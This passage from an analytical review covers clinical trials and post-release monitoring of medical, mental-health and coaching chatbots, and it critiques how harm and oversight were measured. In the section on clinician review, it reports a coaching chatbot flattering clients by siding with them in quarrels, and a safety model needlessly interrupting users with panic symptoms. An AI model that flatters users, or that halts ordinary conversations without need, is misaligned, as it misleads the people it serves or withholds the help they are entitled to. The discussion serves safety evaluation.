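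WEMU reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant. This figure restates the adjusted odds ratio, and listeners would be unlikely to realise that slightly more patients in the group with the tool had failed treatment. Jonathan Chen of Stanford, who wasn't involved in the trial, values it for going beyond simulated tests. Mateen expects tools like this one to have an important incremental effect. The results don't rule this out, and the researchers call for larger studies.

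Both Penda studies compared the tool under a clinician's control with no tool, so they can't show how much harm that control prevented.

### A chatbot with and without staff beside the patient

A trial in China seems to come closer, because it varied whether a member of staff was present. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a hospital specialist. Many patients at these hospitals arrive without a referral, so the specialist starts with no medical history. PreA ran on an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4.0 mini, which newer models have surpassed.

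The patient spends about three and a half minutes answering questions on a phone, by voice or text. PreA then writes a report with the history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist reads it on the patient's phone for about 15 seconds before the consultation. The researchers kept the report on the phone so that doctors couldn't copy the text straight into their notes.

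From February to April 2025, the trial randomised patients of 111 specialists at two hospitals to use PreA alone, use it with a medical assistant, or not use it. The trial analysed 2,069 patients and had three primary outcomes.

| | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Care coordination, rated by the doctor (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Ease of communication, rated by the patient (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |

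Patients who used PreA with an assistant had consultations lasting 3.17 minutes and did about as well as those who used it alone. Tao and colleagues say this confirms that the chatbot can operate autonomously.

That conclusion holds only if "autonomously" means without help using the chatbot. The assistants guided patients through the chatbot, told them that it looked like the messaging app WeChat, and offered technical help. The paper doesn't describe them checking PreA's medical content or stopping unsafe conversations. The result suggests that most of these patients could use the chatbot without help, but it doesn't show what would have happened without safety oversight, because the trial didn't compare different levels of it.

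The primary outcomes couldn't have shown this either. If PreA had left a drug allergy out of its report, the consultation might have been just as short and the patient just as satisfied. In every group, a specialist saw the patient in person before deciding on treatment, so the trial did not vary the most important safeguard.

Doctors in the comparison group received a report with only the patient's age and sex, so it isn't surprising that doctors rated PreA's reports as more helpful. Saving over a minute is valuable in a crowded hospital, but it shortens the consultation, which is when the specialist would discover any errors in the report.

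The researchers checked whether doctors were adopting the chatbot's conclusions by training a program to tell the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who hadn't. The program did little better than chance. Tao and colleagues take this as strong evidence against direct copying. It is weaker evidence against automation bias, since a doctor can accept a wrong diagnosis and write it up in their own words. Doctors' notes and PreA's reports agreed on the diagnosis in 67% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the doctor had left the diagnosis blank.

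### Co-design compared with training on local conversations

Before the trial, Tao and colleagues ran a separate simulation to decide how to adapt their chatbot, PreA, to local needs. They had co-designed PreA with 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 15 physicians and 38 nurses from 11 provinces. These participants tried to provoke bad answers, and the team revised the chatbot's instructions in response. The team then refined it with simulated patients, some of whom had trouble understanding medical language.

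The researchers made a second version by training the co-designed model further on 515 recorded consultations from local clinics. Both versions interviewed the same 300 simulated patients, and experts scored the reports from 1 to 5 without knowing which version wrote each one.

| | Co-designed | Co-designed, then trained on local consultations |
|---|---|---|
| History | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
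| Tests | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The version trained on local consultations gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases where the patient needed one, and suggested no tests in 39% of cases that called for them. The recorded consultations had been short, averaging about one and a half to four minutes depending on the place, and the model learned the clinicians' shortcuts and some of their unfriendly tone. A hospital training a model on its own records should expect it to learn the staff's bad habits too.

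This is good evidence that training on unselected local conversations can make a chatbot worse. It is weaker evidence for co-design, because both versions were co-designed. To measure what co-design added, the researchers would have needed a version with ordinary instructions written without help from patients or nurses. The same panel of experts had also scored PreA while the team was refining it, so the version without this training had already been adjusted to their preferences. Because the patients were simulated, the comparison measured the quality of reports, not harm.

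### Changing who sees the model's answer

A 2026 pilot in Uganda changes whether health workers can see the model's output, which is one part of the oversight arrangement. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* describes a system that helps village health workers in four districts assess people with fever. For the first four months, the system ran in silent mode while the workers made their own assessments. In the next three months, they will see the AI's interpretation beside their own.

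The silent phase records what workers decide when the AI can't influence them, a baseline that most studies of automation bias lack. The organisers report very high agreement between the workers and the AI, but they have not published a percentage or the number of cases. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because both could misread the same case.

Nothing in the account indicates that workers are randomly assigned to see the AI's answers, so the pilot will compare the second phase with the first. In the first phase, test kits ran short, devices performed poorly and supervision had gaps. If supplies and supervision improve in the second phase, the workers' decisions may improve too, even if the AI does not help.

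## Trials of mental health chatbots and AI coaches

In the Kenyan and Chinese trials, a clinician saw every patient regardless of the model's output, whereas a therapy or coaching chatbot talks to people on its own, at any hour and often for weeks. Researchers have tested several of these chatbots in randomised trials, usually with staff checking the conversations in some way, but none of the trials varied the amount of checking. There is fairly good evidence that some of the chatbots reduce symptoms, but much less about how often they go wrong.

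### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a text chatbot from Dartmouth College. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) calls it the first generative AI mental health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial. *Can AI Chatbots Help With Mental Health Treatment?* (Tomasi, 2025) reports that more than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours developing it, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. The team trained the model on dialogues between therapists and patients, which experts wrote using methods from cognitive behavioural therapy. The writers included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Using dialogues written for training should at least avoid the problem PreA's developers had, when their model reproduced bad habits from recorded consultations.

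In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 American adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned participants to use the chatbot, Therabot, or join a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. The results were published in March 2025, so the model is older than those now in use.

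Symptoms fell more with Therabot than on the waiting list in all three groups, at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives average reductions among users of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. Some of these users would have improved anyway, so the difference between the Therabot and waiting-list groups is a better guide to its effect. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a systematic review, reports an effect on depression of 0.845 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large.

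A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on it get no attention and know that they aren't being treated. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active comparison, including in-person therapy of the same length. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used an active comparison in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, which randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot built on solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT or to assessments alone. The ChatGPT group matters because many people would use ChatGPT if they had no specialised tool. Without such a group, a trial can't show whether the expert writing made a chatbot better than a general one.

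Therabot's users rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a therapist. This bond probably helps explain why they kept using it, but someone who trusts a chatbot that much also has less reason to question a bad reply.

### When staff stepped in

Researchers monitored the conversations, according to *The Therabot study*, a blog post by the software vendor Upheal. If the model detected high-risk content such as suicidal thoughts, it prompted the user to call emergency services or provided a button that connected them to a crisis line. Heinz and colleagues report that staff took two kinds of action.

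- Staff intervened 15 times over *users' safety*, for example because somebody had expressed suicidal thoughts.
- Staff corrected *faulty replies* 13 times, for example because Therabot had given medical advice.

Adding these up to 28 "safety events" would be misleading. Users would send suicidal messages even to a perfect chatbot, and an intervention that follows may mean the system is working as planned. A faulty reply is the chatbot's own error. Szoke's *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* treats the two as distinct sources of risk. A clinic would most want to count the cases where both occur, when a user discloses a suicidal plan and the chatbot answers badly.

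Therabot users sent an average of 260 messages each. If about half of the participants had the chatbot and 95% of them used it, roughly 100 people sent 26,000 messages. The 13 corrections then come to only one for every 2,000 messages, but one for every eight users. Both rates cover only the replies that staff noticed and thought worth correcting.

A correction also implies that the user had already received the faulty reply, so its value depended on how soon staff read the message.

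### Why the trial can't show what the monitoring added

According to Dartmouth, the researchers warn that generative AI without clinician oversight can become dangerous to users in a crisis. The warning is sensible, but their trial didn't test it. Staff monitored the conversations of everyone who had Therabot, and the waiting-list group had neither the chatbot nor the monitoring, so the trial shows only that a monitored chatbot reduced symptoms.

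The monitoring could account for part of the benefit, because a person who writes about suicide and then hears from a member of staff has received some human care. Staff intervened in this way 15 times among about 100 users. These interventions are unlikely to explain an effect as large as the one on depression, though they could have made a real difference to a few people.

In a new trial, researchers could give every user the crisis button and automatic alerts, and randomly assign whether staff also read the conversations that raised no alert. Independent clinicians could read everything at the end and count the crises and faulty replies that each arrangement missed. This would measure how much it helps to read every conversation without leaving anyone unprotected, provided that reviewers could still act on what they found.

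Having staff read every conversation would be expensive for a large service. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If each of 1,600 patients sent 260 messages and received as many replies, reading them all at five seconds per message would take about 1,150 hours, or nearly seven months of full-time work. A service of that size would probably have staff read only what its software flagged, so it couldn't rely on the safety record of a trial with closer monitoring.

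### A larger trial in Israel

Kai.AI's chatbot Kai works inside WhatsApp and iMessage. In 2025, Israeli researchers compared it over 12 weeks with group therapy and a waiting list among university students in psychological distress. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues published the results in two papers, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, with 995 students, and *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (2026), with 977. The papers match in product, period and the three groups compared, so they almost certainly describe largely the same students and shouldn't count as two trials. The description of Kai mentions fine-tuning and retrieval from a library of exercises but doesn't name the underlying language model.

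The anxiety scores below come from the 977-student paper, on a scale from 0 to 21 where higher is worse.

| | Before | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 |

Students who used Kai ended up about two points better off than those on the waiting list, but more than half of that gap was because the waiting-list students got worse. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports Shoshani's comment that the study took place during prolonged national stress. Kai may have protected students from that stress, which would be a benefit, though a different one from curing anxiety. Among students whose anxiety started at a clinical level, 52 of 92 with Kai fell below the clinical threshold, compared with 8 of 110 on the waiting list.

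The group sessions were a weak form of therapy for anxiety. They had about 20 students each, and those students ended up about as anxious as the ones on the waiting list. Kai was also available at any hour, while the groups met once a week, and Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference. The trial therefore doesn't show that Kai is better than therapy in general.

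There are other reasons for caution. Dolan reports that Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, although an assistant with no link to the company randomised the students. Students rated their own symptoms and knew which group they were in. The 977-student paper calls the trial preregistered but dates the registration to 12 May 2025, about a month after data collection began on 10 April. According to the ISRCTN registry entry, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing*, students took part for academic credit.

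Software screened all students' messages to Kai for signs such as suicidal thoughts or severe hopelessness, and gave the students details of crisis lines. Licensed clinicians reviewed flagged conversations in real time and could contact the student. They supervised only the flagged conversations and depended on the software to find them.

The results in the 977-student paper don't include counts of flagged conversations, contacts by clinicians or faulty replies. *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* (Baranwal, 2026) reports that there were no serious adverse effects, but without the other counts, readers can't tell whether the clinicians averted several crises or had nothing to do. The trial also excluded the students most likely to need the clinicians: those who were acutely suicidal or psychotic, and those already receiving psychotherapy or psychiatric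 medication.

Two findings might point to harm that an ordinary log of adverse events would miss. Dolan notes that Kai's users became less likely to say that they intended to seek traditional therapy. This is harmless for a student who has recovered, but not for one who later gets worse and still avoids therapy. The loneliest students also wrote roughly 2,490 words a week to Kai, about twice as many as the least lonely, who wrote 1,217. Students who used Kai more also improved more, but Shoshani and colleagues warn that strong attachment to a chatbot can deepen isolation over time. The study provides little evidence on whether this happened, because 36% of the students had dropped out by three months after the programme ended.

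Some chatbot trials have found no benefit. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a trial of Wysa, another mental health chatbot, among people waiting for talking therapy in London. Depression changed by almost the same amount in both groups. Only 76 of the 2,161 patients screened entered the trial, and 30 of those dropped out, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, also reports no benefit for women during pregnancy and after birth.

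### How other studies counted harm

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, a randomised trial of a therapy app, provides the most useful safety comparison. The researchers asked people in both groups to report any adverse health event, physical or mental, whether or not they thought the app had caused it. About 37% of the 322 people with the app reported one, compared with 38% of the 209 in the control group, who did not have the app. These events included injuries, infections and bad weeks at work, and without a control group the 37% could have looked like evidence that the app was harmful.

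The app's users reported 190 events. Only one report mentioned the app negatively, because it hadn't relieved the person's stress at work. No event met the international definition of a serious adverse event in trials of medical devices, but finding none among 322 people is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. Clinical researchers read the reports only once a week, so they could have taken several days to respond to a severe event, and a person in a crisis may not fill in a form.

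The smaller studies had no comparison group or concentrated on whether their safety procedures worked. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults who used a model that the company Slingshot AI had trained for mental health. Depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations within ten weeks, slightly more than the effect in the Therabot trial. But this figure compares people with their own earlier scores, and people often enrol when they feel at their worst, so some might have improved anyway. The researchers also classified 57% of participants as non-responders. Clinicians confirmed that the automatic safeguards had escalated cases appropriately, but finding cases the safeguards missed would require clinicians to read conversations that weren't flagged.

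*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a pilot of 125 people by Spring Health, in which 8% triggered an alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none met the preset criteria for contacting the person. Therabot's staff had intervened 15 times among a similar number of users. The difference isn't evidence that Spring Health's chatbot is safer, because Therabot's users had clinical symptoms or a high risk of an eating disorder, and the two teams may have had different thresholds for acting.

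*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a chatbot that students used alongside group therapy. Therapists could watch the exchanges, and the software was supposed to alert them to harmful content or mentions of self-harm. It raised no alerts, and no participant reported feeling worse because of the chatbot. The paper calls this continuous human oversight, but having access to the exchanges doesn't mean the therapists watched them. If they relied on alerts, they couldn't have told whether the chatbot was safe or the software had failed to detect harmful content.

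| Study | How staff checked | What the study recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot (Heinz and colleagues) | Researchers monitored conversations | 15 interventions over users' safety; 13 corrections of replies |
| Kai (Shoshani and colleagues) | Clinicians reviewed flagged conversations | No count of flags or contacts in the 977-student results |
| Generative therapy app | Researchers read self-reports weekly | Adverse events for 37% with the app and 38% without; none serious |
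| Slingshot AI (Hull and colleagues) | Clinicians checked escalations | Escalations judged appropriate |
| Spring Health pilot | Staff reviewed alerts within two hours | Alerts for 8% of participants; nobody needed contacting |
| Student group therapy pilot | Therapists could watch and receive alerts | No alerts; nobody reported feeling worse |

These records are hard to compare because the studies counted different things. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* says that the Therabot trial noted no adverse events, although staff made 15 interventions and 13 corrections. Both can be true if an adverse event means an injury that actually happened, but the first statement alone doesn't show how often staff stepped in. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a scoping review, found no study that explicitly defined the term for a generative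 chatbot, and only two that reported a formal process for monitoring adverse events.

Alert counts are unreliable because they depend on detectors that often fail. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* found failures to detect a crisis in 78% of the studies it reviewed. Chatbots also differ in how they respond after detecting a crisis. The scoping review describes some that give the user a helpline number, one that also blocks further use of the app, and several whose studies reported no detailed crisis plan. Jimini Health's warning about ending conversations too early also applies to blocking users from the app.

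### The boundary between coaching and treatment

A coach helps a client set and reach goals and presumes that the client is well, so the coach usually has no reason to start by assessing symptoms and risk, as a therapist usually does. But some clients are unwell, and they may mention it only after several sessions. Most coaches also don't need a licence, so the federation's standards described earlier are voluntary for them.

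The main safeguards are therefore a clear limit on what the coach will work on and a rule for referring the client to somebody qualified. A coaching chatbot needs both in a form that software can apply. It has to detect signs that a client needs referral, stop coaching on that subject, name a suitable service and make sure that someone follows up. Losses compound across these steps. If the chatbot detects 80% of clients in distress and half of those contact the service it names, only 40% of clients in distress reach help, even though the chatbot mostly follows its referral rule.

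The employer often pays for workplace coaching, and a client who suspects that an alert will reach the personnel department may hide how bad things are. The company should decide before launch who receives alerts, and tell clients.

Some products cross the boundary between coaching and mental health care. *Adolescents' Well-being While Using a Mobile Artificial Intelligence–Powered Acceptance Commitment Therapy Tool* describes an earlier version of Kai as a personal companion that coaches users in skills from acceptance and commitment therapy. The later trial measured the same product's effect on depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Users in distress probably pay little attention to whether a product is labelled as coaching, so a provider can't rely on the label to keep them away.

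The American company Grow Therapy offers what it calls AI coaching to people who are already seeing a therapist. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) reports 352,649 conversations with this tool between therapy sessions. Calling the tool "coaching" is less risky here because the company can pass concerns to each user's licensed clinician. Someone who downloads a coaching app on their own has no such clinician, although the conversations may be almost identical.

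### Coaching for exercise and diabetes prevention

Jörke, Vainio and colleagues (2024) built *GPTCoach*, a chatbot that draws up a personal plan for physical activity. Its opening conversation comes from Active Choices, a Stanford programme in which human counsellors supported people by telephone. It also uses motivational interviewing, a counselling style in which clients work out their own reasons for changing. The chatbot can look up and chart data from the user's fitness tracker, so it can discuss what the user did last month.

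This system's design draws on human coaching expertise, because the model follows a conversation from a programme that already had evidence behind it. That evidence doesn't automatically apply to the chatbot. A human counsellor who heard that a client got chest pain on the stairs would presumably stop planning a running schedule, but the evidence for the original programme doesn't show whether the chatbot would do the same.

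Participants tried GPTCoach in a laboratory study, which is a suitable first test of whether people will talk to it and find the plan sensible but can't detect problems that appear later, such as a knee injury in the third week. *Bloom* (2025), a later paper on designing coaching interactions for behaviour change, draws on GPTCoach and the Active Choices programme. Expert testing of this kind of coaching should include clients for whom ordinary encouragement is dangerous, such as someone with an undiagnosed heart problem or someone who exercises compulsively. Coaches could write many of these cases themselves, with a physician deciding when the chatbot must stop and refer the client.

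The best-known trial of AI coaching for health tested a different kind of system. *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani, Abusamaan and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI-led programme with remote human coaching for adults with excess weight and prediabetes, which is raised blood sugar that often leads to diabetes. According to ConscienHealth's *Can AI Replace Human Coaches for Diabetes Prevention?* (2025), the 368 participants received either the human-led programme or an app with a connected scale and push notifications. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its earlier choices, guided the notifications.

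None of these accounts mentions a language model. *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Intervention Matches Human Coaching* (Jennings, 2025) dates the start of the trial to October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The trial is good evidence that software can support a lifestyle programme, but it provides almost no evidence about the risks of open conversation, because software that times reminders is far less likely to invent medical advice than a chatbot that writes its own replies.

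After 12 months, 31.7% of the AI group had reached the programme's combined target for weight, blood sugar and activity, almost the same share as in the human-coached group. The researchers designed the trial to show that the AI programme was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. If the two groups were equal in size, the true difference could be nearly ten percentage points in either direction, allowing only for chance.

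Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) reports that an AI app reduced the risk of diabetes about as much as human-led programmes did, though the trial measured benchmarks linked to that risk rather than how many people developed diabetes. EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching* covers follow-up research in which participants still valued human connection, so similar results don't mean that people found the two programmes equally good.

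The target also counts weight loss as success. That is right for most participants, but weight-loss advice could harm someone with an undetected eating disorder, which was the problem with the chatbot Tessa. Researchers can identify such a person in a trial only if they ask about eating habits as well as weight.

### Coaching at work

Research on workplace coaching chatbots started before the current language models. Nicky Terblanche of Stellenbosch Business School in South Africa developed Vici, a chatbot based on goal theory. The school's *Yes, both human and chatbot coaches can help people* describes two kinds of conversation with Vici. In one, Vici asked how important and feasible a goal was and helped the user commit to actions. In the other, the user came back to report progress, think about obstacles and adjust the plan.

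Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial, reported in *Coaching at Scale*, in which 75 people used the chatbot Vici for six months. According to a summary in Coaching at Work (2022), Vici helped them attain their goals but didn't improve their resilience or psychological wellbeing. This is roughly what one would expect from a tool that does little more than ask structured questions about goals.

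Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy*, then compared the Vici results with those of a similar trial with human coaches. Within each trial, participants were randomly assigned to get coaching or not, but they were not randomly assigned to a human coach or the chatbot. The people in the two trials may have differed in ways that affected how easily they reached their goals, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

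Stellenbosch Business School's *SA chatbot as efficient as a human coach for goal-attainment* (2023) describes Coach Vici as using generative AI and states that research has shown it to be "just as efficient as a human coach" in reaching goals. But the trials published in 2022 tested an earlier design built around structured questions. A generative version may well coach better, but it can also say things the earlier design never would, such as whether to stop taking an antidepressant, so the earlier results shouldn't count as evidence for its safety.

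de Haan, Terblanche and Nowack (2026), in *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot*, coaching, bring human and chatbot coaching into one randomised comparison. This is a better design than comparing two separate trials. The outcomes in its title are goal attainment, wellbeing and self-efficacy, which is a person's confidence in their ability to do what they set out to do. All three are mainly measures of usefulness.

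### What the two fields record as harm

The mental health trials used different definitions of harm, but most of them monitored for it. Together they counted suicidal statements, corrected replies, alerts, self-reported health events and serious adverse events. None of these counts covers dependence on the chatbot or a decision to avoid human care. The trials also used symptom scales, which can show that people are getting worse.

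Adverse events are not among the outcomes highlighted in the coaching studies. *Coaching at Scale* lists goal attainment, resilience, wellbeing and stress. The diabetes trial's main outcome combines weight, blood sugar and activity. GPTCoach's laboratory study was too short to capture harm from following a plan for months. The published outcomes for workplace coaching don't show how many clients disclosed distress, how many the chatbot referred or what happened to them afterwards.

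Measuring wellbeing is a partial safeguard, but an average score can hide serious harm to a few people. If 72 of 75 clients gain one point and the other three lose 20 points each, the average still rises slightly, and a report based on that average would show no harm from the coaching.

Missing records are also weaker evidence than a recorded zero. If a study had followed up all 75 clients and found no serious harm, it could have put an upper limit of about 4% on the true rate, but without data on harm it can't set any limit. Coaching may be safer, because most clients are well and the subjects are milder. But since nobody assesses clients at the start, they may include people whom a mental health trial would have screened out, such as those who are acutely suicidal.

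Recording harm in coaching would take little extra work. Researchers could ask every participant at the end whether anything in the coaching had made them feel worse or do something they regretted. They could also ask about physical harms relevant to the subject, such as injuries in exercise coaching or skipped meals in weight coaching. A qualified person could read a random sample of conversations for distress that the chatbot missed, and check whether each participant it referred to a service had reached it.

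## Monitoring and user feedback after release

A trial follows a few hundred people for a few weeks, with paid staff looking for harm. After release, a service has far more users and usually no research staff, so the organisation needs a routine way to notice when a conversation has gone wrong. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) surveyed 2,174 hospitals and found that 31.5% already used generative AI in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Some were adopting it without complete safeguards.

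*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns developers to monitor whether the model's behaviour drifts, and the organisations that use it to monitor whether it is safe in their clinics. This division is sensible, but developers rarely learn what happened to a patient, and hospitals may not know that the model has changed.

### Five harmful conversations in 10,000

Suppose a service holds 10,000 conversations a week, five of them harmful, and staff read a random 2%, or 200 conversations. The chance that the sample includes none of the five is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so staff have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one each week. They would need seven weeks for an even chance of finding one. To have a 90% chance every week, they would have to read about 3,700 conversations a week.

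Random sampling is still worth doing because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem first. It can reveal harms that nobody had thought to look for, and it measures common faults well. If 5% of replies ignored part of the user's question, the weekly sample would contain about ten such replies.

Suppose the service also runs a classifier that catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, it finds four of the five harmful conversations and raises about 100 false alarms. Staff then read about 104 conversations instead of thousands, but only about one in 26 is harmful, which makes it hard to stay alert.

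The one case in five that the classifier misses is a bigger problem than it looks, because a classifier tends to miss the same kind of case every week. One that looks for suicidal language won't flag a wrong drug dose. If staff also read 2% of the unflagged conversations, they would find one of the missed cases about once a year. A service therefore needs both the classifier and staff review, and it should keep checking the estimate that the classifier catches 80% of cases.

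### An audit of 20,000 conversations

Slingshot AI has published such a check for its mental health chatbot, Ash. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. The conversational model can offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier checks for signs of risk. For the audit, another language model read each conversation four times and flagged possible risk.

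This judge flagged 800 conversations. The classifier had already caught 456 of them, so clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk of suicide or self-harm in 80. The conversational model had given crisis resources anyway in 77 of these, but not in the other three, which were all about self-harm.

The audit shows how much a service can depend on a second safeguard. Even if all 456 of the classifier's detections were genuine, it missed 15% of the risky conversations that the audit found. One user had set up a private code of shapes and colours to describe self-harm and how close they were to it. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag the messages.

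Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800 conversations. The 800 include 264 in which clinicians found no risk. Among the 80 conversations that got past the classifier, the rate was about one in 27. Both rates are correct, but the second is more useful to a clinic that wants to know how well the last safeguard works.

The judge may also have missed cases, so clinicians read a further random sample of 600 conversations without seeing its verdicts. They found six with a risk of suicide or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that the failure rate across all conversations is at most about 0.5%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 conversations a week could have about 50 failures a week. The failure rate among risky conversations is much less certain, since six successes out of six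 are compatible with a true rate of up to 39%.

This record is more informative than what most companies publish, and the random sample makes it much more credible. But it covers only suicide and self-harm, and most of the researchers work for the company. The audit also checked only whether people received a crisis number. It did not establish whether anyone called it, or what happened to the three people who didn't receive it.

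### What clinicians noticed that software had not

Grow Therapy combines automated checks with clinician review to monitor its coaching tool, which supports people between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* describes a safety model that reads each message while the coaching model writes its reply. If the safety model detects a serious concern, the software pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Another model scores every conversation afterwards. Clinicians read the safety events first. They also sample low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily, and add a random sample of unflagged ones.

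The clinicians found that the safety model was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services. The company adjusted the threshold and reports fewer needless interruptions with no loss of detection. A client whose conversation stops whenever she describes a racing heart may learn not to mention it. These false alarms are easy to overlook because people don't file incident reports about being given a helpline number.

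They also noticed that the coach tended to take the client's side in quarrels, agreeing that the other person was at fault instead of helping the client think about their own part. A service therefore can't judge its advice by how positive users sound. According to Grow's automatic scoring, clients used more positive or hopeful language by the end of 61.9% of conversations. But a client who has just been told that a quarrel was entirely her friend's fault may well sound more hopeful too, so this measure could rise as the advice got worse.

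The company wrote this account of its own product, and no group of clients used the coach without these checks, so the account can't show how much harm the fixes prevented.

### Overrides and ratings

Whenever a clinician rejects a draft or dismisses an alert, the override is recorded. These records take no extra work to collect and cover every case, but their meaning is often unclear. At Penda Health in Nairobi, managers could look through more than 8,000 model responses a day. Korom and colleagues note that a high rate of unheeded red alerts could mean that clinicians hadn't seen them, hadn't read them or had decided not to follow them. Each explanation calls for a different response, and managers have to ask the clinicians which one applies. Override records also miss the most dangerous event, a clinician accepting a wrong answer.

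Ratings are much rarer. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model built into the record system of an American academic medical centre, where users could click thumbs up or thumbs down after each answer. They did so in 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%) between September 2025 and April 2026. If users of the imaginary service above rated harmful conversations at the same rate, the chance that at least one of the five in any week had a rating would be about 8%.

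The users who rate answers are also unrepresentative. Registered nurses gave feedback much more often than average, while residents used the system a lot but rarely rated it. Unell and colleagues predicted rejections better when they knew the user's profession and department than from the question alone. Ratings therefore depend partly on who gives them. A hospital that sees its approval score rise should check whether the answers have improved or a different department has started rating them.

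Written comments are more useful for finding faults. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) analysed 107 comments on a tool that listens to consultations and writes notes. Some clinicians complained that it attributed remarks to the wrong speaker. The team rewrote the tool's instructions to distinguish patient, clinician and family and switched to better speech recognition. It then received far fewer of these complaints.

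Error reports fell from 78.6% of the comments in September to 30% in December. The repairs probably explain part of this fall, but frustrated clinicians may also have stopped using the tool or stopped sending comments. Complaint counts are hard to interpret without data on how many people still use the system and how much they use it.

### When satisfied users are wrong

Patients usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes them poor judges of whether the reply is correct. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which six clinicians rated replies to 59 patient messages for information quality and empathy, and 30 members of the public rated their satisfaction. The public preferred the AI's replies to the clinicians' in all the specialties tested. Their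 satisfaction did not necessarily match the clinicians' ratings, and among the replies written by clinicians, they tended to be more satisfied with longer ones. The study was small and used past messages, but it gives hospitals good reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of accuracy.

Knowing who wrote a reply can also affect its rating. Hu and colleagues summarise an experiment by Cavalier and colleagues in which 1,455 people preferred AI-written replies that physicians had lightly edited, but were slightly less satisfied if they knew AI was involved. A service's ratings could therefore fall when it starts disclosing AI involvement, even if the advice stays the same. A related problem arose in the Kenyan trials, where patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere.

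Expert judgement can also be wrong. One of the three Ash users who got no crisis resources wrote afterwards that the chatbot had helped and that the urge to self-harm had gone. The clinicians still counted the conversation as a failure because Ash had not followed the safety protocol. That is safer, since the next person's urge might return an hour later. But the user knew something the clinicians couldn't see in the transcript, and a service that ignores such comments will lose information about what helps.

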